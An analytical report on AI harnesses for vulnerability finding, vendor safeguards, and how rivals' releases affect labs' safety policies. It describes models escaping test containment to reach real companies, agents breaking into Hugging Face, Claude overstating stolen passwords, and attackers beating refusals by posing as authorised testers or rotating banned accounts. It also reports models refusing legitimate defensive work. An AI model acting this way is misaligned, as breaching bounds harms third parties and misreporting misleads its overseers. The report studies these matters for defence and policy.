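An AI security product consists of a model, a harness, and the vendor's rules on who may use the product and on which systems.

*Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) describes a flaw-finding procedure that Provos built on IronCurtain, a free research harness. It shows how much of the work can happen outside the model. A coordinating agent reads a journal of the search so far, but never the code under investigation, and chooses which specialised agent to send next. Each agent starts with an empty memory and catches up from the journal and saved files, so a long search doesn't overwhelm the model. The agents read the code to find a possible flaw, then run it to check, starting with a small test of a single function and moving to the complete system only when they need to.

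A harness can also supply expertise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who were trying out an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The add-on contains a digest of more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases that a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. With these examples, a model may detect errors in a program's logic that it would otherwise miss.

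The three parts don't have to come from the same supplier. HexStrike AI, a free program from 2025, lets a user connect Claude, GPT or Copilot to more than 150 existing security tools. It provides little more than the harness. Nobody vets its users, and the safeguards are those of whichever model the user connects.

### Which safeguards does a vendor inherit?

A vendor that builds on a closed model sends its customers' work through the laboratory's service, where refusals, filters and monitoring apply. The laboratory can also end the vendor's access. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own machines gets only the refusals trained into the model and has to build any other safeguards itself.

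Provos ran into the inherited safeguards himself. Closed models had helped him search for flaws without refusing. But when he wanted a working exploit to establish how serious one flaw was, Claude Opus 4.7 refused, later helped with part of the work, and then refused again. By then he had enough evidence to rate the flaw as severe. The safeguards hindered a legitimate researcher but still allowed some of the exploit work, so a vendor that relies on them can't count on its product to work reliably or on the safeguards to prevent misuse.

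Some defenders couldn't get even routine help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused when a team asked them to check its own software. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for a similar reason after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to its account, quoted by Willison, commercial models had refused to analyse its logs of real attack commands because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. A security vendor whose product might fail during an incident has a strong reason to choose open weights, even if it has no interest in serving attackers.

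Monitoring also becomes harder when users reach a laboratory's model through a vendor. The laboratory may see only a single business account sending thousands of exploit-related requests, which is normal for a security company. One malicious customer among hundreds would be difficult to spot, and banning the account would cut off all the others. The vendor can notice misuse more easily because it knows who its customers are and what they are testing. This is presumably why Anthropic reviews security firms' products one at a time.

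The safeguards that agent software inherits from a closed model don't help much against attackers who open accounts faster than the model's developer can close them. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a trade in anonymous access to premium models, with software that automatically registers accounts and switches between them. An attacker with this access can run free agent software on a closed model and replace each banned account at little cost.

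### How much does the harness add?

In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo (2026) tested whether a better harness could make up for a weaker model. He compared open-weight models with Claude Opus at finding bugs, first inside Claude Code and then with IronCurtain. The open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, matched Opus on every target.

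GLM-5.1 has the same base model as GLM-5, so its advantage over GLM-5 must come from post-training. Iozzo concludes that post-training matters more than a model's architecture. This also complicates his main finding, because the open-weight model that did best was better trained, so the harness can't account for all of its score. His comparison covers only finding bugs, and Opus is the strongest model in it. It doesn't show that a harness would make an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview, or that it would help as much with exploits.

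Provos makes a stronger claim, that finding vulnerabilities is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". His best evidence is that his procedure still worked after he changed the model. He first used IronCurtain with Opus 4.6 to find an unreported flaw in a widely used media program. He then ran the same procedure with GLM-5.1 on a different software library, where it found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for eighteen years and produced a demonstration confirming it.

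GLM-5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per run over five runs, compared with about 10 million for a run with Claude Opus or Sonnet. Because Z.ai charges less per token, a search still cost about as much as with Sonnet, which Provos puts at $30, and much less than the $150 for Opus. The GLM-5.1 runs took place on Z.ai's servers. A smaller model that might have fitted on an ordinary workstation could not follow the procedure, so the harness didn't remove the need for expensive hardware or a hosted copy.

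Provos's attempt to repeat Anthropic's best-known discovery, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, is less convincing. He aimed IronCurtain at the code that contains the flaw, and he knew that code well because he had added it to OpenBSD in 1998. Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but could not demonstrate it, so he steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it crashed a test machine. Confirming a flaw in a known location is far easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Provos used what he learned to improve the procedure. He says the next searches ran without steering, although the media flaw still needed some human help at the final stage of testing.

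Several companies have reached similar conclusions with their own tests:

- Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes replications with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in a free coding harness. The procedure ran many attempts in parallel and had a second reviewer discard weak findings.
- Hacktron's *Open-weight models vs frontier models* put eight models in turn into the harness of its commercial product and counted the real flaws that each found in one web application. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by a narrow margin. The fixes for those flaws appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

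Both companies sell security services built around their own procedures, so they benefit if customers believe the procedure matters more than the model. Hacktron's test also covered only one application.

Cloudflare, a network company with access to Mythos Preview, had less reason to understate or exaggerate the model's abilities, and its experience more clearly separates finding bugs from exploiting them. Cloudflare reports that other leading models in the same harness found a fair number of the same bugs. They would describe an interesting bug and explain why it mattered, but stop without working out whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview went on to combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit. Since the harness was the same, the difference came from the model.

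Strong models may need little help of this kind. In Anthropic's *Zero days*, Claude found flaws in open-source software using ordinary programming and debugging tools, without a specialised harness or instructions for using the tools. Sukhareva (2026) compares leading models' scores in two harnesses. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% in OpenAI's own harness and 78.0% in an independent one, while Opus 4.7 scored 68.9% and 66.1%. Smaller open models can lose more than ten points on coding tests when moved out of their developer's harness. If the same holds for hacking, a good free harness helps smaller open models more than leading ones and shortens the capability lag for finding flaws.

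A harness also can't make every finding useful. ndurner (2026) reports that a security review by the firm Least Authority, which used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, found six serious bugs along with many duplicates and false alarms. Defenders and attackers both have to sort through such findings, though an attacker needs only one that works.

### From a vendor to an attacker

The simplest way to spread the capability is to publish the software for free. Hadrian, an Amsterdam company that sells automated penetration testing, released its flaw-finding agents as OpenHack under the MIT licence. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* says the company had just reported hundreds of issues in open-source applications, a dozen of which the Dutch government uses. According to ndurner, Visa published a harness that finds flaws, fixes them and checks the fixes, using what the company learned in Project Glasswing.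 Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from outsiders, but it would have had trouble keeping good working methods inside the programme, and defenders would have been worse off if it had succeeded.

An attacker could also buy a product from a vendor that does little to vet its customers, or steal a customer's login. Contractors are another possible route. XBOW's *Terms and Conditions* allow a customer's consultants, contractors and agents to use the service. This is ordinary for business software, but it means that the vendor may never deal with the person using the product. The unapproved access to Mythos Preview was a lapse of this sort, though it involved a model, not a product.

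Attackers may not need a security product. In one campaign, the attacker mainly used Hermes Agent, a free agent program made for everyday office and programming work, with a DeepSeek model to do the reasoning. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned this because the agent had accidentally exposed its own files on the internet. Rules for security vendors would not have affected that attacker.

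### What happened with HexStrike AI and Villager?

In late August 2025, the software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in its NetScaler network equipment. Check Point's *Partner POV Hexstrike AI When LLMs Meet Zero Day Exploitation* reports that over the next twelve hours, people on underground forums discussed using HexStrike AI to find and attack vulnerable machines. One claimed to have succeeded, and others offered lists of apparently vulnerable machines for sale. Attackers also claimed that the tool cut the work from days to under ten minutes.

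Check Point, a security company, named no victim and did not report testing the ten-minute claim, but its article presents the time saving as a fact. People who sell access to hacked machines have a reason to exaggerate. Attackers were already exploiting one of the three flaws when Citrix disclosed it, so break-ins through that flaw don't show that HexStrike AI worked.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected China-linked attacker had deployed HexStrike AI and Strix, another penetration-testing program, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike AI mapped the targets' systems and chose its next tools without waiting for instructions, while Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked them. This is much stronger evidence than forum talk because Google's investigators had analysed the operation, though they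 did not say whether the attacker got in.

Villager appeared on the official public library of Python software in July 2025. It connects DeepSeek models to a standard collection of hacking tools. A user types a goal in plain language, and Villager breaks it into smaller tasks. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) traced it to Cyberspike, a Chinese group with little visible business presence. An earlier Cyberspike product contained a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers, which could record keystrokes and take over webcams. Villager's working environments erase their activity logs after 24 hours, although an honest tester normally wants to keep such records for the client.

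Regalado and Rousseau counted 10,030 downloads in about 50 days, or about 200 a day, but during their investigation they saw only a little over 200 every three days. If both figures are right, most of the downloads must have come earlier. Automated systems routinely copy and scan new packages in the library, so an early burst may have involved few people. The researchers also say that finding Cyberspike's tools on VirusTotal, a site where people submit files for virus checks, confirms that attackers were using them, but a submission shows only that somebody had a copy. The researchers named no victim of Villager. Their employer, Straiker, sells protection against attacks by AI agents.

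A third free program, CyberStrikeAI, is linked to a much larger set of break-ins. In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that CyberStrikeAI was running on one of the internet addresses AWS had published, and that the address had exchanged traffic with a FortiGate firewall.

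The link doesn't show that CyberStrikeAI caused the break-ins. The attackers got into the firewalls through login pages that were exposed to the internet and had weak passwords, and AWS saw no sign that they exploited a flaw in the FortiGate software. They also had many other AI-written scripts, and plans from at least two commercial AI services. When they met patched or well-defended systems, they mostly failed and moved on. They could not fix an exploit that didn't work, even with the help of the models and the software around them.

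Assured (2026) reports that the same attackers had used HexStrike AI, a free harness, in December 2025 and replaced it with their own system within eight weeks. AWS rated their skill as low to medium, but with AI's help they could build a substitute that quickly. If HexStrike AI had never been published, they would probably have been delayed by some weeks.

| Free program | Evidence of spread | Evidence of use against real targets |
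|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI | Forum posts within hours of the Citrix disclosure | Deployed against two East Asian companies; used by the firewall attackers before they built their own system |
| Strix | Not reported | Deployed against the same two companies |
| Villager | 10,030 downloads in about 50 days | No named victim |
| CyberStrikeAI | 21 internet addresses in January and February 2026 | Ran on an address used in the firewall attacks |

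Some of the 21 addresses may belong to legitimate testers. None of these counts measures how many attacks would not have happened without the programs.

### Do vendors check who owns the target?

A commercial vendor can refuse to attack a system until the customer proves control of it. Usually the customer does this by placing a code from the vendor on the website or in the public records that direct traffic to it, which an outsider normally can't do. Aikido's *Domain Verification* offers both methods, and Aikido's *Scope of Assessment* requires that the customer own or control every target.

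Snyk, which sells a website scanner, asks for similar proof because its tests can look like malicious attacks. Loureiro explains in *Why do we require you to verify the ownership of a domain?* that the product runs only light scans until the customer supplies that proof. AWS Security Agent, Amazon's testing product, also verifies ownership with a code. A customer who has permission to test a system but can't place the code may apply for an exception, and AWS then asks for the business purpose and a justification. Professional testers need this exception because they usually work on clients' systems, but a fraudster might also obtain one by persuading a support employee with a plausible story and a forged contract.

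XBOW's published instructions focus on limiting where the product can go rather than on checking who owns the target. The customer lists the domains that XBOW may attack and those it may only visit, and XBOW blocks everything else at the network level, according to its *Scope configuration*. Before a test, XBOW confirms that the target responds and that the login details work (*Checking configurations before assessment*). A working login is weak evidence of permission, because anyone can open an account on many websites. XBOW may screen customers in other ways, for instance during a sale, and its terms mention collecting data for identity verification. Judging by the published instructions alone, though, Aikido, Snyk and AWS make it harder for a customer to attack a stranger's systems.

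Proof of ownership protects the website being tested, but it does less for everyone else who runs the same software. An attacker could install a popular open-source program on his own domain, pass every check and ask a security product to look for flaws in the program. Any zero-day he found would also work on other people's copies. To guard against this, a vendor would need the kind of identity checks and monitoring that AI laboratories use, to see who the customer is and what he does with the results.

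XBOW's network-level blocks also guard against a model going beyond the permitted targets without being asked to. In tests during 2026, models from Meta, Google and Anthropic reached the systems of real companies. Irregular, the firm that also tested GLM-5.3, was involved in the Meta and Google tests. The test environments should have contained the models but did not. No customer had set out to attack the companies, so checks on customers would not have prevented these incidents. The same could happen with a penetration-testing product, where a block that the model cannot override protects better than an instruction to stay within bounds.

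### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a precedent. It is a commercial program that testers use to imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. Its maker, Fortra, screens buyers, but criminals obtained older copies, removed the licence protection and passed them around. These cracked copies became a standard tool of ransomware gangs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* compares Villager to Cobalt Strike, as do Regalado and Rousseau.

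In March 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share security information, obtained a US court order that let them disrupt servers running cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. Their case rested partly on copyright. In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led an international police operation that reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week.

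Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said that, after detection, servers now stayed up for an average of less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. The effect is large, but Fortra did the counting and could count only the copies it detected. Fewer copies also may not mean fewer attacks, since Microsoft had reported in 2022 that some attackers were already adopting Sliver, a free alternative.

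Much of this would be hard to repeat with AI harnesses. Fortra could go to court over unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, but OpenHack's MIT licence lets anyone copy it. Cobalt Strike also took years of specialist work to build, while the firewall attackers replaced HexStrike AI in eight weeks. Police and service providers can still take down servers that run a free program if they can link them to crimes. Team Cymru found the 21 CyberStrikeAI addresses because the program identifies itself to anyone who scans for it. If a harness depends on a closed model, the laboratory that runs the model can also close the attacker's account. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines, with a harness that doesn't identify itself, leaves much less for police, service providers or laboratories to find.

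## Does a careless release lead other developers to loosen or tighten their rules?

OpenAI's and Google's policies let them relax their own requirements when a rival offers a similar model with fewer checks. Anthropic dropped an unconditional safety promise partly because it expected such rivals. But after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic opened its strongest hacking model to everyone. Anthropic let many more vetted defenders use Mythos. OpenAI tightened its rules that summer, but the main change followed an accident of its own.

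### What a careful developer loses

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer's filters stop 40 serious attacks a year while nobody else offers a comparable model. A rival then publishes one without filters, and the people behind 30 of those attacks switch to it. The first developer's filters now stop only 10 attacks a year but cost as much as before.

Safeguards may even cost more, because legitimate customers can also switch to a laxer rival, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Safeguards also use computing power that a laxer rival can use for something else. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

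If the first developer relaxes its filters, a second careful developer faces two less restrictive rivals, one of which may be a company its customers already trust. The second developer loses more business, and its own filters prevent even fewer attacks. The rival whose release started this can also defend that release more easily, because a company known for caution now offers much the same thing. In the unilateralist's curse, one developer's misjudgement is enough to cause harm. Here, developers after the first can loosen their filters without misjudging anything, because each release reduces what the next developer's restrictions can achieve.

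The pressure to loosen rules is weakest for the newest models. Open-weight developers have been 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, so a careless release rarely matches them. GLM-5.3 made it less useful to withhold a model with Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, but Mythos 5 was much better, and removing its safeguards would still have given attackers new capabilities. If rivals' releases do lead developers to loosen their rules, they should do so first for models that are several months old.

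### What the policies allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause about rivals. It covers the case in which another leading developer releases a model at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
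- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI introduced it. If every developer adopted the last condition, none would let its safeguards become weaker than those of its laxest rival. But they could all weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stricter than that rival's, which would allow very weak safeguards if the rival publishes weights without meaningful ones.

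GLM-5.3 shows how the clause might work. A model can reach "High" in hacking by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. GLM-5.3 arguably does this, although specialists directed it in Anthropic's tests. If so, OpenAI could have considered lighter safeguards for its own similarly capable models. It would have had trouble justifying them for GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable, because they would probably have increased the overall risk.

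OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and how well those companies protect them. The three conditions do not apply to this ordinary decision. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on any model beyond the "High" threshold, so outsiders could notice a large change but might not learn that a rival was the reason.

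Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar rule. Before releasing a model that has reached a dangerous level, Google considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, past incidents, and what other public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The rule itself does not include a promise like OpenAI's to stay more protective than the rival.

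Google may also accept its protection against theft of a model's weights if it matches what other developers give similar models. This comparison works well when at least one developer has strong security, but if they all have weak security, each can pass by matching the others.

Google acknowledges in the same document that some safeguards reduce the risk to society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. This is a good reason to want common rules, but a weaker reason for one company to relax its own, since even a partly effective safeguard may stop some attackers.

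### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise than it does now, and that promise did not depend on what its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below an acceptable level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say it included a commitment to pause development.

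On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues more fully that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

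So Anthropic loosened its commitment because it expected rivals to be careless, before it believed that a careful developer had lost ground by pausing. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, argues that the change was smaller than it looked, since earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

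The new policy has three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clearly leads everyone else, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it does. And if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a release.

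Anthropic has not promised to delay if a competitor has caught up and is careless. It says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its policy doesn't cover, but outsiders can't hold it to that. In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

If Anthropic goes ahead in such a case because its contribution to a high risk is small, it must explain the comparison with its rivals in a published risk report. When the comparison is a major factor, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the policy, must approve the report. These steps make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit how much risk it may accept.

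The February change removed the best-known example of a developer promising restraint whatever its rivals did. It did not directly weaken a rule about hacking models, because this policy uses "highly capable" to mean models that can automate AI research, and its table of dangerous capabilities has no row for hacking.

### How small increases add up

Developers have a good case for measuring marginal risk. If a rival has already published a model for anyone to download, a second company that offers an equally capable one to the same people at the same price may add almost no risk. Comparisons are also easier than absolute estimates, since nobody can say with confidence how many serious attacks a model will cause. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that the nuclear energy and transport industries already use marginal risk, but that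 measuring it against competitors is unusual.

A problem arises when each developer measures its release against a baseline that already includes every other developer's releases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers cause 100 serious incidents a year with the tools they already have. Each developer accepts a release if it adds no more than 5% to the current total, and each release adds exactly 5%.

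| Release (illustrative) | Incidents a year before | Incidents a year after | Increase the developer measures | Increase over the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 105 | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5th | 122 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 155 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

If each release raises the total number of incidents by a share r, n releases multiply the original number by (1 + r)ⁿ. At 5% per release, there are 63% more incidents after ten releases, even though every developer kept to its rule and measured its own effect correctly. If they had all compared the total with the original 100 incidents, only the first release would have passed.

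The result depends on each release adding something new. If later models mostly duplicate earlier ones, each adds fewer incidents than the last. With additions of 5 incidents, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, the total never goes above 110, and relying on the marginal-risk argument does little damage. Ten near-copies of GLM-5.3 might follow this pattern. A series in which each model is a little stronger, cheaper or easier to run probably wouldn't, because each would enable attacks by people who couldn't carry them out before. The open-weight releases of summer 2026, from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, look more like such a series.

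Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer may reasonably treat them as permanently available. The owner of a closed model with weak filters can still repair the filters later. But if a second company has loosened its own rules in the meantime, attackers can use that company's model after the repair.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed historical baselines are clear and consistent but could hold back a developer whose rivals have weaker safeguards. In the illustration, the second developer might lose its customers to a competitor that ignores the rule, and the number of incidents would rise anyway.

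OpenAI uses both a fixed baseline and one that can change with its rivals' behavior. It tracks a capability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it with existing tools (for example, those available as of 2021). It credits Meta's framework as one influence on its criteria. The 2021 comparison keeps a dangerous capability on OpenAI's list even if several companies now offer it. But OpenAI can still change the safeguards it requires for that capability in response to what its rivals do.

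Anthropic's approach is to report the two risks separately. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what other developers' models already make possible. Reporting both risks would reveal the drift in the table, whereas a company that published only its own 5% would hide it. The reporting would stop the drift only if somebody acted on the larger number.

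### Has a developer used a clause about rivals?

OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment under its clause. Its public statements in the second half of 2026 instead describe tighter safeguards. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company was strengthening its monitoring and containment. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* said that Astra required stronger safeguards because it had reached the "Critical" level in hacking.

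Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework. The new version could keep the current clause, tighten it or drop it.

It is harder to tell whether a developer has used a rival's carelessness to justify an ordinary release. Google or OpenAI could have approved a release partly for this reason without calling it an exception. To find out, an outsider would need to see the internal assessment and know what the company would have decided if the rival's model had not existed.

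### Who copied whom?

Several developers restricted access to hacking models after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users a week later, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in a limited pilot, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Restraint appears to have spread from Anthropic to the other companies.

OpenAI is a poor example of this, though. It had started its vetting programme in February, two months before Project Glasswing, and it probably could not have trained and tested GPT-5.4-Cyber within a week of Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's October tiers look more like OpenAI's programme than the original Glasswing. If there was copying, it went in both directions, and some of it widened access.

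Z.ai's staged release is a better example, although it resembled the American programmes only until Z.ai released the weights. A two-week delay does little harm to a company's business, but keeping the weights private would have taken away Z.ai's main way of competing. Developers may therefore copy only the forms of restraint that do little harm to their business.

Google revised its framework on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic's announcement, according to the update notice on Flynn, King and Dragan (2025). The revision added an earlier warning level for biological and similar weapons and for the risks of AI research, but not for hacking. Any influence Anthropic's decision had on Google that spring did not extend to this part of its written rules.

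If these companies were reacting to anyone, they were all reacting to a careful release. The main change after GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers a careless release, was that Anthropic opened Mythos to more defenders in October. One possible reason is that withholding it had become less useful. Another is that defenders needed better tools once attackers could download GLM-5.3. The first reason would justify weaker filters for everyone, while the second would justify access only for people who can show they do defensive work. Anthropic's decision fits the second better, because its safeguards stayed strict for unverified users.

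OpenAI's own accident had a clearer effect than any rival's release. The company attributed its August changes to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be "Critical". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". In September, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models and accepted a competitive loss, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. A company that responded only to market pressure would hardly have done this while its rivals kept working.

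Companies adopt some of their written rules because of the law. xAI (2025) states that its framework complies with California's frontier AI transparency law, and the June version (xAI, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI's documents also suggest that the law has an influence. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law, covers harmful manipulation. However, compliance on paper doesn't guarantee strong filters. In FAR.AI's tests, the filters on xAI's Grok 4.5 were among the easiest to get past of any closed model's.

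Reputation and fear of liability are also plausible motives, but they are hard to separate, because a company whose agents break into someone else's systems has to worry about customers, regulators and lawsuits at once. OpenAI restricted training runs that outsiders never see. Reputation alone would usually give a company little reason to do that, but these runs had already caused a public incident. Z.ai had gone public in January and had shareholders to reassure, and it may also have wanted to avoid trouble with its government.

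Outsiders can see when each company acted but not which of these reasons was decisive. They also can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in 2026. Internal records of the decisions would help most, especially any that list the options a company rejected. Without those records, the best test is whether developers remove the public filters from their older hacking models as open-weight equivalents appear, while keeping them on the newest ones. That would be good evidence that careless releases lead to loosening.

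## Have real attacks grown because of less careful developers?

Attacks run by AI agents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, and many of the attackers used models from DeepSeek, whose safeguards have done badly in tests. It is much less certain that the attackers needed those models. Hackers have used Claude for similar work, and most of the attacks investigators have described relied on stolen credentials and known weaknesses, not new exploits.

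### What would count as evidence

An attack is good evidence against less careful developers if investigators or the victim have confirmed it, somebody has identified the model, and there is reason to think the attacker couldn't have managed with another tool. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an attacker without DeepSeek can still try to talk Claude or GPT into helping. He depends on a less careful developer only if the refusals, bans or prices of careful developers would have stopped him.

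Identifying the model used in an attack is also difficult. An attack with Claude leaves records on Anthropic's computers, but Z.ai has no records when someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private server. The victim sees only commands that could have come from any model.

Much of what investigators know about which models attackers use comes from the attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike, an American security company, identified the models used by four hacking groups because all four had left their servers open to the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). Several of the cases below were discovered the same way. A group that secured its servers would probably have escaped notice, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that open-weight models do little harm, and equally weak evidence that many attacks are going undetected. The known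 cases also overrepresent developers who look for misuse and publish what they find.

### Attackers who used Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, a group it attributes to the Chinese state. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025), which relies on Anthropic's own report, says Claude Code did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security professionals with permission to test the targets. Claude then worked for days with little guidance, though it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

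The case doesn't support the worry about less careful developers, but it does show what a careful one can do after its model's refusals fail. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign through its monitoring, banned the accounts, and warned the targets.

The four groups that CrowdStrike identified were active between May and August 2026. They mostly used Claude, along with DeepSeek's models, and often told the models the same story that they were doing authorised testing. One group targeted Argentine healthcare providers and compromised at least 15 organisations. These attackers had access to Claude, so the attacks might well have happened even if DeepSeek had never published a model.

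In another case, Google reported in May 2026 that a criminal had probably used AI to find and exploit a zero-day in a popular administration tool and was planning to use it on a large scale. Google says it stopped the attempt. Nobody has publicly named the model, but Google doesn't believe its own Gemini was involved, according to IT Brew's *What you need to know about Google’s AI exploit discovery*.

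### Attackers who used DeepSeek

Attackers were using open-weight models by June 2025. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) recounts Google's finding that APT28, a Russian state hacking group, used malware that queried Alibaba's Qwen model for commands during operations against Ukraine. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, which could have blocked its access.

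Most of the newer cases involve ARTEX, a free penetration-testing harness that a Chinese engineer published in July 2026. The operator sets a goal, planning agents divide it into tasks, and other agents carry them out. ARTEX doesn't include an AI model but can connect to almost any. Its author withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but researchers have since counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

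The FBI examined ARTEX servers that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's small Flash models. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". This is the most direct official evidence that weak safeguards attract attackers.

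Cost might explain much of DeepSeek's popularity, though. CrowdStrike estimated that ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion. At the rates implied by AISI's cyber-range tests, that many tokens would cost roughly $1,200 with Claude Opus and $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, assuming each test run used its full token allowance. An attacker with hundreds of targets might prefer DeepSeek even if it refused as often as Claude.

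Three campaigns from that autumn show what these attackers did.

Between late September and early October, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. According to the FBI, the attackers stole data on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX files from the attackers' own servers and thinks an individual based in China was probably responsible. Vehent, citing a Korean broadcaster, writes that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, supplemented by GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*, a Vietnamese report, says that the attacker also used Claude. The targets included online services that returned customers' records without properly checking who was asking. Attackers can exploit this type of flaw, which Vehent says security engineers have been reporting for twenty years, without a model that can break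 into Chrome.

CrowdStrike says that **Vapor Panda**, a Chinese espionage group, attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October, using ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike told a reporter that the group had compromised about 140 targets, but its report confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike has moderate confidence in its evidence for the others. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that no government or victim had confirmed the findings by early November.

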